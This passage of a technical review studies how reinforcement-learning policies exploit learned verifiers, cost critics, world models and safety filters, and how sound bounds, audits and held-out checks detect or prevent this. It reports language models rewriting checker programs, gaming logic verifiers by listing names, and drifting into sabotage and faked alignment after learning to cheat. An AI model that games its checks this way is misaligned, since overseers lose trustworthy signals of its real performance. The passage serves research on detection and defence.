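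A third verifier, with 3 billion parameters, gave its verdict directly instead of writing out its reasoning first. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's estimate throughout training. Its precision (0.90) and recall (0.78) were also higher than the fine-tuned verifier's, so a verifier can be both accurate and resistant to exploitation, though a test on a fixed set of answers doesn't measure that resistance.

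### Random, untriggerable and triggerable errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect verifiers for language models. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs, and distinguish three kinds:

| Kind of error | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random, unrelated to the content of the output | Slower learning, sometimes a lower final level |
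| Systematic, but the policy cannot trigger it | Gradual loss of accuracy, or little effect |
| Systematic, and the policy can learn to trigger it | True success stalls or collapses |

Random errors weaken the training signal but don't reverse it unless they are very frequent. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability b. A correct answer then gets an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one gets a, a difference of 1 − a − b. When a = b = 0.2, the difference is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. When a = b = 0.5, the difference is zero and the model can't learn from the reward. At higher error rates, training favours wrong answers.

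In one study in the review, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. But another model collapsed with only 30% flipped, which the formula does not predict. Random errors can also lower the final level if training stops after a fixed number of steps, as happened in the experiment with misread features.

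The policy cannot trigger verifier errors that are tied to particular problems, such as a test suite that misses a bug. In one case, inadequate tests for short programs inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. Accuracy on held-out problems barely changed, and incorrect programs that passed the tests did not become more common over 800 steps.

The distinction between random and systematic errors comes from a controlled experiment by Egashira, Vero and colleagues in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a verifier whose only errors were ones they had planted. In some runs, the verifier also accepted any answer that contained a certain word.

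Gupta and Joshi found that final accuracy depended heavily on the word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to begin its answers with it but mostly still did the arithmetic correctly, and final accuracy was 64.3%. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by an arbitrary number as its supposed output, and final accuracy was 0.6%. With an exact verifier, final accuracy was 85.6%.

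Rewarding the word "python" reinforces the whole way of answering that the word usually appears in, although a policy could in principle just add the word to a correct calculation. Egashira and colleagues therefore measured each trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is how much better or worse than average the answers containing it score on the true check. They repeated the experiment with a range of three-token phrases and compared the results with how common each phrase was before training.

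Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Those with a positive one led to a plateau, because the policy soon received full reward whether or not it solved the problem. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common as the policy learned the task, and also led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative one mostly faded away, because learning the task made them rarer. This last result resembles the negative leakage in Moya and colleagues' analysis, where progress on the task reduces the errors.

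Another of their experiments shows why a verifier's error rate can mislead. When the verifier accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one, accuracy reached a plateau. The researchers then halved the accepted range, so that the verifier accepted wrong answers on only one side. This verifier made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

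Wrongly rejecting correct answers did less harm. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one of the models learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

A learned verifier with fixed weights always gives the same output the same score, so its errors are systematic. Studies that find training tolerates random errors therefore offer little reassurance about such a verifier. Whether training triggers its errors depends on the policy as well as the verifier, and partly on luck. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, five of ten otherwise identical runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

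Earlier training can make it easier for a model to find an exploit. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle and the program that checked the solution, which the models could rewrite. Rewriting the program is tampering with the verifier rather than causing it to misread an answer, but a model must be able to find either kind of exploit to use it. When *Countdown-Code* trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat.

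They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model before reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the check, but about 1.2% had passed by cheating. Two models that had not cheated before now did so in 80% to 90% of their attempts at the peak of training. One model of similar size still hardly cheated.

Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion is partly true by definition, since they call an error exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it. The distinction is useful only if it predicts which errors a policy will find, but measuring conditional advantage requires the true check. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

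### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

Learning to hack may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks later sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned in unrelated tests. In March 2026 Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with openly available models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Their models often learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The worst affected model in their main experiments framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials on three others. A comparison model that could not cheat during training also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so hacking may not explain the whole effect.

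Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in a 70-billion-parameter model. Misbehaviour rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the rise, as MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour depends on the model treating its cheating as wrong, not just on the reward being mistaken. In all three studies, the exploits were recognisable cheats, such as ending a program before its tests could run, and the researchers often described them to the model in advance. A policy that drifts into exploiting a learned verifier's errors may have no comparable sign that it is cheating, so these results may not apply to it.

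## Can a differentiable safety check be built that a policy cannot fool?

A differentiable safety check can be built that a policy cannot fool, but only relative to a mathematical model of the system and a written definition of safety. Some differentiable checks compute a bound that never understates how badly the system could behave, so no amount of training on the bound will get an unsafe system accepted. These checks may still reject safe systems, and training on the bound can reduce performance. Control researchers also use learned safety checks that have no such guarantee, and policies exploit them.

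### Cost critics

In constrained reinforcement learning, a policy must maximize reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. The cost might be 1 for every step in which a robot touches a hazard and 0 otherwise. A *cost critic* is a network that predicts the total future cost of taking an action in a given situation. Policies exploit its underestimates, much as they exploit a reward critic's overestimates.

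Suppose the limit is 25 and ten unsafe actions each have a true cost of 30. If the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, each action has a 16% chance of being scored within the limit, and there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten will be. Unsafe actions often earn more reward, since the quickest route may go through the hazard, so maximizing reward can lead the policy to choose an action the critic has wrongly scored as within the limit.

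Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* that estimation errors matter more in cost critics than in reward critics. A reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, but training compares a cost critic's estimates with a fixed limit. If the cost critic underestimates the cost of every action by 10, the policy can exceed the limit even though the ranking is right.

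*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured the bias in two standard methods on simulated robot tasks. The researchers ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes, averaged the actual costs and compared them with the critic's estimates. The critics underestimated the cost consistently and by a wide margin. The paper's remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states that the policy recently visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. This brought the estimates close to the true costs, and the policies exceeded the cost limit much less often.

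Simply making the critic more pessimistic did not work as well. When Gao, Ding and colleagues replaced the memory with a fixed extra cost, the policy earned less reward, and it broke the limit more often with an extra cost of 5 than with 3. They also tried training two critics and using the higher estimate. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, which they attribute to correlation between the two networks. In the example above, adding a second critic would cut the chance that an unsafe action passes the check from 82% to 23% if the two critics' errors were independent, but would leave it at 82% if they made the same errors.

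MICE also needs to measure actual costs regularly, because it adjusts the size of the extra cost by comparing the critic's estimates with the actual costs of episodes that the current policy has just run. This is easy in a simulator that reports every violation. The robot arm's engineers, who wait five minutes for each verdict, could do it far less often.

Guo and colleagues studied the harder case in which the policy learns only from a fixed set of recordings. They trained four cost critics and used the average of their predictions plus two standard deviations as a cautious estimate. Suppose the limit is 10 and the critics predict costs of 8, 9, 9 and 10 for the current policy. The average is within the limit, but the cautious estimate is above it, so training puts more weight on reducing cost.

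On four simulated running robots, the policies incurred between 0% and 89% of the permitted cost. None of the six methods that Guo and colleagues compared with this one stayed within the limit on all four. But the method also keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and they did not test it without the two standard deviations, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Critics fitted to the same recordings may also share an error. Their estimates would then be wrong but close together, so the added caution would be small.

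Another way to make a cost critic cautious is to have several critics each predict a range of possible costs, pool the predictions and discard the lowest. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) combine this method with a limit on the policy's exploration. They acknowledge that the limit does not control costs effectively while the critics are inaccurate, especially early in training.

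### Policies that train in imagined worlds

A *world model* is a network that predicts what will happen next if the policy takes a given action. A policy can train on episodes that the world model generates, which is useful if real trials are slow or dangerous. *RENEW* (2026) describes the weakness of this approach as *model exploitation*, in which the policy finds situations that the model predicts wrongly and uses them to earn high returns that do not carry over to the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalises this as an inversion of value, similar to the hackable pairs of Skalse and colleagues, with the learned model as the proxy.

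*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) gives an unusually clear example from a video game in which two teams of heroes fight and destroy each other's towers. The policy trained on episodes of 1,400 time steps imagined by a world model. In real games, its kills, deaths and wins all fell because it was learning to stop fighting. No measurement taken inside the imagined games tracked this change. The world model was well calibrated on the games it had learned from, but on the policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as occurred.

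Robot world models have a related fault. They often predict success for actions that fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of successful robot tasks and altered the actions, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early. They ran the altered actions to see which failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a world model with ordinary additional training gave a success-like score (above 0.5) to 80% of 484 failing sequences but only 69% of 1,196 successful ones, so a high score was no evidence of success.

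Xu and colleagues then trained the model on the failures and successes from the altered recordings. In their main run, the share of failing sequences with a success-like score fell to 30%, and in four separate runs it ranged from 30% to 43%. The model also became better at telling failures from successes, although it gave a failing score to 38% of the successful sequences, up from 31%. On a different set of longer tasks, the retrained model gave a success-like score to only 2.5% of the failures, but it also scored 99% of the successes as failures.

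These tests measure errors that a policy could exploit, without training a policy to exploit them. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) did train policies, some in a world model and others in a repaired version of it. The repair used simulated examples of how different actions change the outcome. On a real robot, whose operator did not know which policy was running, the policies trained in the original model succeeded in 46.0% of 200 trials, and those trained in the repaired model in 76.5%. The improvement shows that errors in the world model mattered a great deal, but the original policies may have failed because they learned too little from the model, rather than because they exploited it.

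Exploitation is not inevitable. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when a controller used a learned model to swing up a simulated two-link pendulum. The paper suggests two reasons: the controller looked only a short way ahead, and it made a new plan at every step. Errors therefore had little time to grow before the controller saw the real state again. In the video game, by contrast, the policy had 1,400 imagined steps over which errors could grow.

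A policy can exploit a learned *safety filter* for a simpler reason. The filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if a network predicts danger. If the policy trains with the filter in place, the filter replaces most unsafe actions before they can earn reward. Training favours the unsafe actions that the filter wrongly allows whenever they earn more reward than the safe alternatives.

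### Certificates and the gaps between samples

Better data make a learned check more accurate, but they do not prove that it is right everywhere. Control engineers obtain proofs with *certificates*, which are functions that can exist only if the system is safe. One kind is the *barrier function*, which gives every state x a number B(x) and must meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every state where the system may start.
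- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, B is also at most 0 in the next state.

If a system meets these conditions, the function's value starts at or below zero and can never rise above it, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. A *Lyapunov function* instead proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the system reaches the target.

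Certificates for complicated systems are hard to find by hand, so researchers train a neural network to meet the conditions on sampled states. The certificate is then another learned verifier, and meeting the conditions at every sample does not prove that they hold between samples. Suppose states range from 0 to 1 and the researchers test 1,000 of them, at 0.0005, 0.0015, 0.0025 and so on. If a condition fails only between 0.5006 and 0.5014, every test passes, but the certificate does not guarantee the safety of a system that enters this gap.

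One way to close the gaps between tested states is to limit how fast the tested quantity can change. Suppose a condition requires a margin to be positive, and the margin changes by at most 10 per unit of x. Every state is within 0.0005 of a tested one, so its margin is at most 0.005 lower. If the margin exceeds 0.005 at all 1,000 tested states, it is positive everywhere. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) uses this method for systems with random disturbances, where the certificate has to fall on average. The drawback is the number of tests, since 1,000 values for each of six state variables would give 10¹⁸ states to test.

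Another way is to have an exact solver search for a *counterexample*, a state in which a condition fails. Suppose a policy moves the system from x to x − 0.5x³, and the proposed Lyapunov function is x². The engineers have sampled states between −1.9 and 1.9, where x² always falls. A solver that searches from −2.5 to 2.5 may return x = 2.2. The next state is about −3.1, so x² rises from 4.8 to 9.8. The engineers add 2.2 to the training data, retrain the policy and the Lyapunov function, and repeat the search until the solver proves that no counterexample exists.

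Training in this loop can still exploit the gaps between samples, since fixing the failure at 2.2 may create another one elsewhere. But the solver is not learned, and the engineers accept the certificate only when the solver finishes without finding a counterexample. The loop may therefore run forever, but it can't end with a false certificate unless the solver is faulty. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett note in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) that it is unclear which counterexamples to add in each round and how many. Exact solving is also slow. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

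### A bound that can only err on the safe side

A *sound bound* is a limit that the worst case cannot exceed. Computing one is faster than finding the exact worst case. The simplest method, *interval propagation*, replaces each number in a calculation with a range that is certain to contain it.

Take the function relu(x) − relu(x) + 0.5, where relu(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The two relu terms cancel, so the value is always 0.5. Suppose the system is safe if the value is at least 0, and x can be anything from 0 to 1. Interval propagation works through the calculation one operation at a time:

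| Operation | Range |
|---|---|
| First relu(x) | 0 to 1 |
| Second relu(x) | 0 to 1 |
| First minus second | −1 to 1 |
| Add 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |

Interval propagation calculates the lowest possible difference as 0 − 1 = −1, which would require the first term to be 0 while the second is 1. This can't happen because both terms contain the same x, but interval propagation doesn't account for that. The lower bound of −0.5 is therefore too low, and the check rejects a safe system.

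The opposite mistake is impossible. Each range contains every value that the quantity can take, and perhaps some that it cannot, so the lower bound is never above the true minimum. If m(θ) is the true minimum for a policy with parameters θ and L(θ) is the computed bound, then

L(θ) ≤ m(θ) for every θ

This inequality holds for any θ that gradient ascent on L might reach, whereas a learned verifier's accuracy depends on where training takes the policy. Gradient ascent is possible because the ends of each range come from additions, multiplications and maxima, which are differentiable almost everywhere.

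More computation can also tighten the bound. If we split the inputs into 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, the lower bound is 0 on each half, which is just enough to prove safety. With ten pieces it is 0.4. But splitting each of six state variables into ten pieces would make a million regions to check. More sophisticated methods, such as CROWN, bound each quantity by straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. In this example, relu(x) equals x throughout the range, so the two terms cancel and CROWN gives exactly 0.5.

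### Training for systems that are easy to bound

A policy can improve its bound without becoming safer. Suppose the function is relu(kx) − relu(kx) + 0.5, where k is a positive parameter that training can change. The true value is 0.5 whatever k is, but the interval lower bound is 0.5 − k. Gradient ascent on the bound reduces k, and the check accepts the system once k reaches 0.5, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. If k also determined how sharply a vehicle steers, training would make the vehicle steer less sharply and perform worse just to pass the check.

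The true safety margin can fall while the lower bound on it rises. Suppose training reduces the margin from 0.9 to 0.3 but raises the bound from −0.2 to 0.1. This is reward hacking if the designers care about the size of the margin, but the loss is limited because the margin cannot be lower than the bound. Designers who care only about whether the system is safe have lost nothing, and the bound, now positive, gives them a proof of safety.

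Chaudhury and colleagues demonstrated the harmless version on a simulated vehicle that steers towards a goal. They used CROWN to compute a box around all the positions the vehicle could reach at each step, and penalised the policy for large boxes. The vehicle drove almost identically whether the penalty was heavy or light, but the boxes were much smaller with the heavy penalty. Proving equally tight limits for the lightly penalised policy would have taken a slower verifier.

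A loose bound can prevent a proof of safety. In a task with two obstacles, Chaudhury and colleagues trained a policy whose commands were a linear function of the vehicle's state, plus a constant. Its sampled paths avoided both obstacles, but the boxes overlapped one of them, so the check could not confirm that the policy was safe. A neural network trained in the same way reached the goal in 24 steps, with every box clear of the obstacles. The network was easier to verify, presumably because its greater flexibility gave it more ways to satisfy both the bound and the task.

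Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) ran the largest experiments here, in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*. They added a penalty to an ordinary safe reinforcement learning loss, which applies when the computed range of future states overlaps the unsafe region. The range gets looser with each predicted step, so they began with one step and gradually extended the horizon. If one controller could not be verified from every starting state, they trained more controllers for the remaining states.

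They compared their policies with those of six other safe reinforcement learning methods, none of which trained on a bound. The table shows the number of steps for which the verifier could prove each policy safe from every permitted starting state, and the policy's average reward.

| Simulated task | Steps proved, trained on bound | Steps proved, best other method | Reward, trained on bound | Reward, other methods |
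|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 326–383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 287–393 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 339–411 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 362–374 |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 | 122 | 79–145 |

Only lane following shows a large loss of reward, and there the comparison of steps overstates the benefit. The best other policy earned a reward of 383 and could be proved safe for 80 steps from 99.8% of the starting region. It failed to reach 80 in the comparison only because of the remaining 0.2%. The policy that could be proved safe for 80 steps from the whole region earned 44% less. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the other policy behaves from that 0.2%, where it might keep the vehicle in its lane even though the verifier could not prove it.

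On some harder tasks, training on the bound also improved safety as measured by ordinary sampling. In the task of avoiding moving vehicles, the other policies stayed safe through a full 500-step episode for 88% to 94% of sampled starting states, while the policy trained on the bound had no violations in 10 million samples. It also earned the highest average reward, so improving safety does not always reduce performance.

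### When the program around the policy is abrupt

Interval bounds have useful gradients if the calculation is smooth enough, but real controllers often contain if-statements. In an example from Yang and Chaudhuri's *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (2022), a network computes y from an input x between −5 and 5. The program returns x + 10 if y is at most 1, and x − 5 otherwise. The returned value is safe if it is at most 1.

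Suppose interval propagation finds that y lies between −2 and 2. The first branch returns a value between 5 and 15, which is always unsafe, and the second returns a value between −10 and 0, which is always safe. Within the first branch, no small change to the network makes the result safer. Training has to move y above 1 so that the program takes the second branch.

Yang and Chaudhuri make this possible by choosing a branch at random, in proportion to how much of y's range leads to it. Three quarters of the range from −2 to 2 is at or below 1, so the unsafe branch has probability 0.75. The training signal then combines a pathwise gradient, which makes each branch safer, with a score-function gradient, which makes unsafe branches less likely.

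Sampling branches makes the training loss unsound. If an unsafe branch has a probability of 0.1%, 50 samples will miss it 95% of the time. A policy could therefore reach a low loss by making an unsafe branch rare instead of eliminating it. Yang and Chaudhuri guard against this by running a separate, sound analysis that covers every branch after training.

On 15 small test problems, this analysis proved between 70% and 100% of the trained programs' possible paths safe. An earlier method that followed only the slopes of the bounds scored 0% on 11 of those problems. On four larger problems, including a thermostat and an aircraft that has to avoid another, the newer method made at least about 80% of paths provably safe with only 200 training examples. That is a large improvement, but proving 80% of paths safe does not establish that the system is safe. On one of the four problems, balancing a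 pole on a cart, the policy also imitated its demonstrations less accurately as the share of paths proven safe rose.

More precise bounds can make training harder. If engineers split the inputs into very small pieces, each piece leads to only one branch, and the training signal for moving between branches disappears. In the limit, the bound becomes as abrupt as the true check. Some looseness is therefore useful during training, even though a tighter bound is better for the final proof.

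### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the period the engineers analysed. The lane-following policy has a proof for 80 steps, but an episode lasts 500. For the remaining steps, the only evidence of safety is that no violations occurred in the samples. In one of their examples, Chaudhury and colleagues obtained a guarantee with no time limit. The box of states that the vehicle could reach at step 23 lay entirely inside the box for step 22, so once the vehicle is in the step 22 box, it can never leave.

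The proof also depends on the model of the world, because Wu and colleagues represent each vehicle's motion with a neural network and assume that the network is exactly right. If it is wrong, a policy trained on the bound can move towards situations that the network wrongly predicts are safe, as the video-game policy did in its imagined games. The verifier would then correctly prove that the policy is safe in the model, but the real vehicle could still crash. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models for robots and found substantial gaps in how they reproduce the failures of real policies, so this is a serious concern for any proof that relies on such a model.

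Engineers can allow for model error by widening the computed ranges. If each predicted position may be off by up to 1 centimetre and the errors add up, the range after 50 steps has to extend 50 centimetres further in each direction. This is sound only if the error can never exceed 1 centimetre, and a test on recorded data can only reveal the largest error in the recordings. The certificate method that tests states on a grid has a similar gap, since it assumes a limit on how fast the system's behaviour can change from one state to the next.

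A proof cannot correct the written specification either. If the robot arm's simulation omits the power cable, the proof omits it too. The vehicle and drone tasks above assume that each moving obstacle follows a known path at constant speed, so their proofs do not cover an obstacle that swerves.

The last gap is between exact arithmetic and computer arithmetic, which has limited precision. In the usual 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes out as 1. A verifier that ignores rounding can prove something false about the network that actually runs. In 2020 Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to find misclassified images that a supposedly exact verifier had ruled out. Zombori and colleagues then built networks with weights of very different sizes, which made such a verifier certify behaviour that the networks did not have.

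Interval propagation can allow for its own rounding by always rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. But in 2025 Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed that this may not be enough for a deployed network. The interval bounds the network's output in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network's output also depends on the hardware's precision and the order in which it adds numbers. The researchers built networks that behaved differently depending on these details, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. These were deliberate attacks, and a policy that trains on a bound has no obvious reason to develop such weights. The danger is greater if someone can tamper with the network before the engineers verify it.

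## How can exploitation be detected during training?

A learned verifier gives an unsafe motion that it accepts the same reward as a safe one, so a rising score can reflect either progress or exploitation. More logging does not solve this. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete training record, with every prompt, output and verdict, and the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step, can be identical whether or not the policy produces errors that the verifier accepts. A detector therefore also needs either information about which outputs are correct or an assumption about how exploits differ from correct outputs.

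### Two possible truths, one record

If the verifier, the initial policy and the random numbers are the same, training the arm proceeds identically whether every motion the verifier accepts is safe or some of them hit the bin. Both runs start from the same policy, so at each step the policy proposes the same motion, the verifier returns the same score, and training makes the same update. The true check would distinguish the two cases, but training doesn't use it.

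An alarm computed from the record must therefore go off in both cases or in neither. If the alarm is partly random, it goes off equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing that some accepted motions are unsafe does not help much. Motions that pass over the left side of the bin might be safe while those that pass over the right side hit it, or the reverse might be true. The record is again the same in both cases, so a monitor that labels a given motion from the record gives it the same label in both and is wrong in one. If the monitor guesses at random, its chances of being wrong in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

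In the same two cases, a change to training that makes right-hand motions rarer removes errors in the first and safe motions in the second. Moya and colleagues therefore conclude that no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct outputs in some cases.

The proofs assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct output. Allowing it to reject some correct outputs only adds more possible sets of correct outputs, so it does not help the monitor. Most importantly, the proofs assume that any pattern of errors among the accepted outputs is possible, even one where the only safe motions go through the table. Anyone who knows where the table is can exclude that pattern. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee that covers every possible set of correct outputs, but a monitor may still work well on a particular task.

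This makes the results less surprising than they sound, but they are still useful for testing any proposed detector. For example, Huang and colleagues saw a sudden jump in reward when their policy began to answer with gibberish. A policy could also produce such a jump by learning something useful, so treating the jump as a warning assumes that real progress is gradual. Warnings based on the sharpness of the reward or the size of its gradient need a similar assumption.

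### How many audits are enough?

An audit runs the true check on an output that the learned verifier accepted. If a share q of the accepted outputs are errors, the chance that n random audits find none is (1 − q)ⁿ. The table shows how many audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and how long they would take on one computer at five minutes each.

| Share of accepted outputs that are errors | Audits needed | Computing time |
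|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 1.2 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 4.9 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 12.4 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10.4 days |

These numbers are small compared with the million checks that a training run might need, so audits can be practical even when training on the true check is not. If n audits find no errors, the engineers can be 95% confident that the share of errors is below about 3/n.

Finding one error that the verifier accepts does not establish reward hacking, because most policies produce some of these errors before training. In the first example of the arm, 2 of the early policy's 82 accepted motions were unsafe. The engineers need more audits to tell whether the unsafe share of accepted motions is growing. A rise from 2% to 4% would equal two standard errors if they audited about 580 accepted motions from each version of the policy.

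Engineers can estimate the true reward as p(1 − q), where p is the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. They need this estimate as well as q, because the true reward can rise while q rises. The formula counts only accepted outputs, so if the verifier also rejects some correct ones, the engineers have to audit rejected outputs too.

The engineers may prefer to audit suspicious-looking outputs more heavily. Suppose they flag 100 of 1,000 accepted motions as suspicious and audit 50 of those, but only 30 of the other 900. They find 10 errors in the first group and 1 in the second. Each error in the first group represents two, and the error in the second represents 30, so they estimate 20 + 30 = 50 errors, or 5%. Without weighting, 11 errors in 80 audits would give 14%. The weighted estimate is right on average but noisy, since more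 than half of it comes from a single motion. It also doesn't cover any group the engineers never sample.

Audits can also be wrong, especially if a person does them. If a reviewer recognises only half of the errors, detecting a 2% error rate takes 299 audits instead of 149. If the policy has learned a kind of error that the reviewer never recognises, no number of audits will find it.

### Verifiers held out from training

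Where the true check is unavailable or too costly, other verifiers can stand in for it. Wan and colleagues propose a *held-out panel* for robots, a set of verifiers that the policy never trained against. The engineers score the first and last versions of the policy with both the training verifier and the panel, then divide the panel's gain by the training verifier's gain:

transfer ratio = panel gain / proxy gain

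Suppose the proxy reward rises from 0.82 to 0.95, a gain of 0.13. If the panel's acceptance rate rises from 0.79 to 0.83, the ratio of the panel's gain to the proxy's is about 0.3. If the panel's rate instead falls to 0.66, the ratio is −1. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both gains as well as the ratio, since the ratio is unstable when the proxy gain is small. If the proxy had gained only 0.01, a random change of 0.02 in the panel's acceptance rate would move the ratio by 2.

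A ratio below 1 does not always indicate exploitation, because random mistakes by the panel can also lower it. Suppose the training verifier is perfect, but the panel randomly rejects 20% of correct outputs and accepts 20% of wrong ones. If true success rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the panel's acceptance rate rises only from 0.50 to 0.68, so the ratio is 0.6 even though the whole gain is real. A negative ratio is harder to explain by random panel mistakes. The ratio is meaningful only if both scores are on the same scale, such as acceptance rates.

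The larger danger is that the panel makes the same mistakes as the training verifier. If three panel members each accept 10% of a policy's unsafe motions, all three accept only 0.1% of them when their errors are independent, but 10% when their errors coincide. Verifiers fitted to the same data, or built on the same pretrained network, are more likely to share errors. Hong and colleagues' eight image scorers often missed distortions, so a panel of them might well accept the distortions that a policy learns when trained against any one of them.

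Wan and colleagues recommend nine measurements, including the panel. Two of the others also concern verifiers that a policy trains against. One is the change in the verifier's error rate between outputs of the first and last versions of the policy, labelled in the same way. This is the most direct measure of exploitation, but it needs audits. In the first example of the arm, the share of accepted motions that were unsafe rose from 2% to 37%. The other is the number of false positives found by deliberately searching for them. Wan and colleagues report that nobody in robotics has yet run such a search against a learned verifier, and that every agreement rate in their survey comes from behaviour that was not optimised to fool the verifier.

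Engineers can search a verifier for loopholes before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this for programs that check code and other structured outputs, by feeding them large numbers of generated inputs. This may expose faults such as accepting printed text as evidence that a program works. But such a search cannot reliably predict which fault a policy will use, as the verifier that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned showed.

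### Why a calibrated margin stops working

Some verifiers come with a statistical guarantee on their errors, which might help expose an exploit. The usual method is *conformal prediction*. Engineers run the verifier on outputs whose true results they know, record its errors, and use a high percentile of those errors as a safety margin. A margin set at the 95th percentile should cover the error in 95% of later cases, whichever verifier is used. This guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which here means that later outputs come from the same pool as the ones used to set the margin.

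The verifier in the arm's-reach example estimates the true safety margin 1 − a² as 1 − a² + 0.1a⁴, so its estimate is too high by 0.1a⁴. On test actions between −1.5 and 1.5, 95% of the errors are at most 0.41. The engineers therefore accept an action only if its estimated margin is at least 0.41. Within the test range, the check now accepts only actions between −0.79 and 0.79, all of which are safe.

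Outside that range, the correction has almost no effect. The verifier wrongly accepted every action beyond 2.98 before the correction, and every action beyond 3.06 after it. At a = 4, the corrected estimate is still 10.2, while the true margin is −15. Because the correction only subtracts a constant, a policy that trains on the corrected estimate follows the same slope as before.

Wan and colleagues point out that training on a verifier and keeping only the outputs it scores highly both break exchangeability. A guarantee that holds for a fixed policy can therefore weaken once a policy trains against the detector. Recalibrating once does not fix this, because the next round of training changes the outputs again. Online versions of the method recalibrate continuously, but they guarantee the right coverage only in the long run and need a steady supply of true results, which here means audits.

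### Changes that should make no difference

A detector can work without the right answer if it can test for a property that every right answer must have. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) applies this idea to logic problems about trains. Each problem lists several trains, their cars, and whether each train goes east or west. The model has to write a short general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary check applies the rule to the listed trains and accepts it if it gives the correct direction for all of them.

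A model can pass this check without finding a rule, by listing the eastbound trains by name. *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing* detects this by renaming every train and car while keeping their colours and other attributes the same. A real rule still gives the right directions after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. The test needs only the model's answer, not its parameters or reasoning, so outsiders can apply it to a commercial model.

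Helff and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and setting on 1,000 problems at four levels of difficulty. The table gives results for the hardest 250. The last column is the sum of the other two, which is the result the ordinary check would have given.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Passed only the ordinary check | Accepted by the ordinary check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
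| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

The ordinary check would have ranked the weakest of these models first. Some of the lists were also hard to spot by eye. For example, GPT-5 wrote one as a rule about trains that contain particular named cars.

Helff and colleagues conclude that such shortcuts are specific to models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checks. No model without such training used them, but two of the three Olmo models with it didn't either, and GPT-5 nano produced almost three quarters of the shortcuts. How OpenAI trained its models is also partly guesswork.

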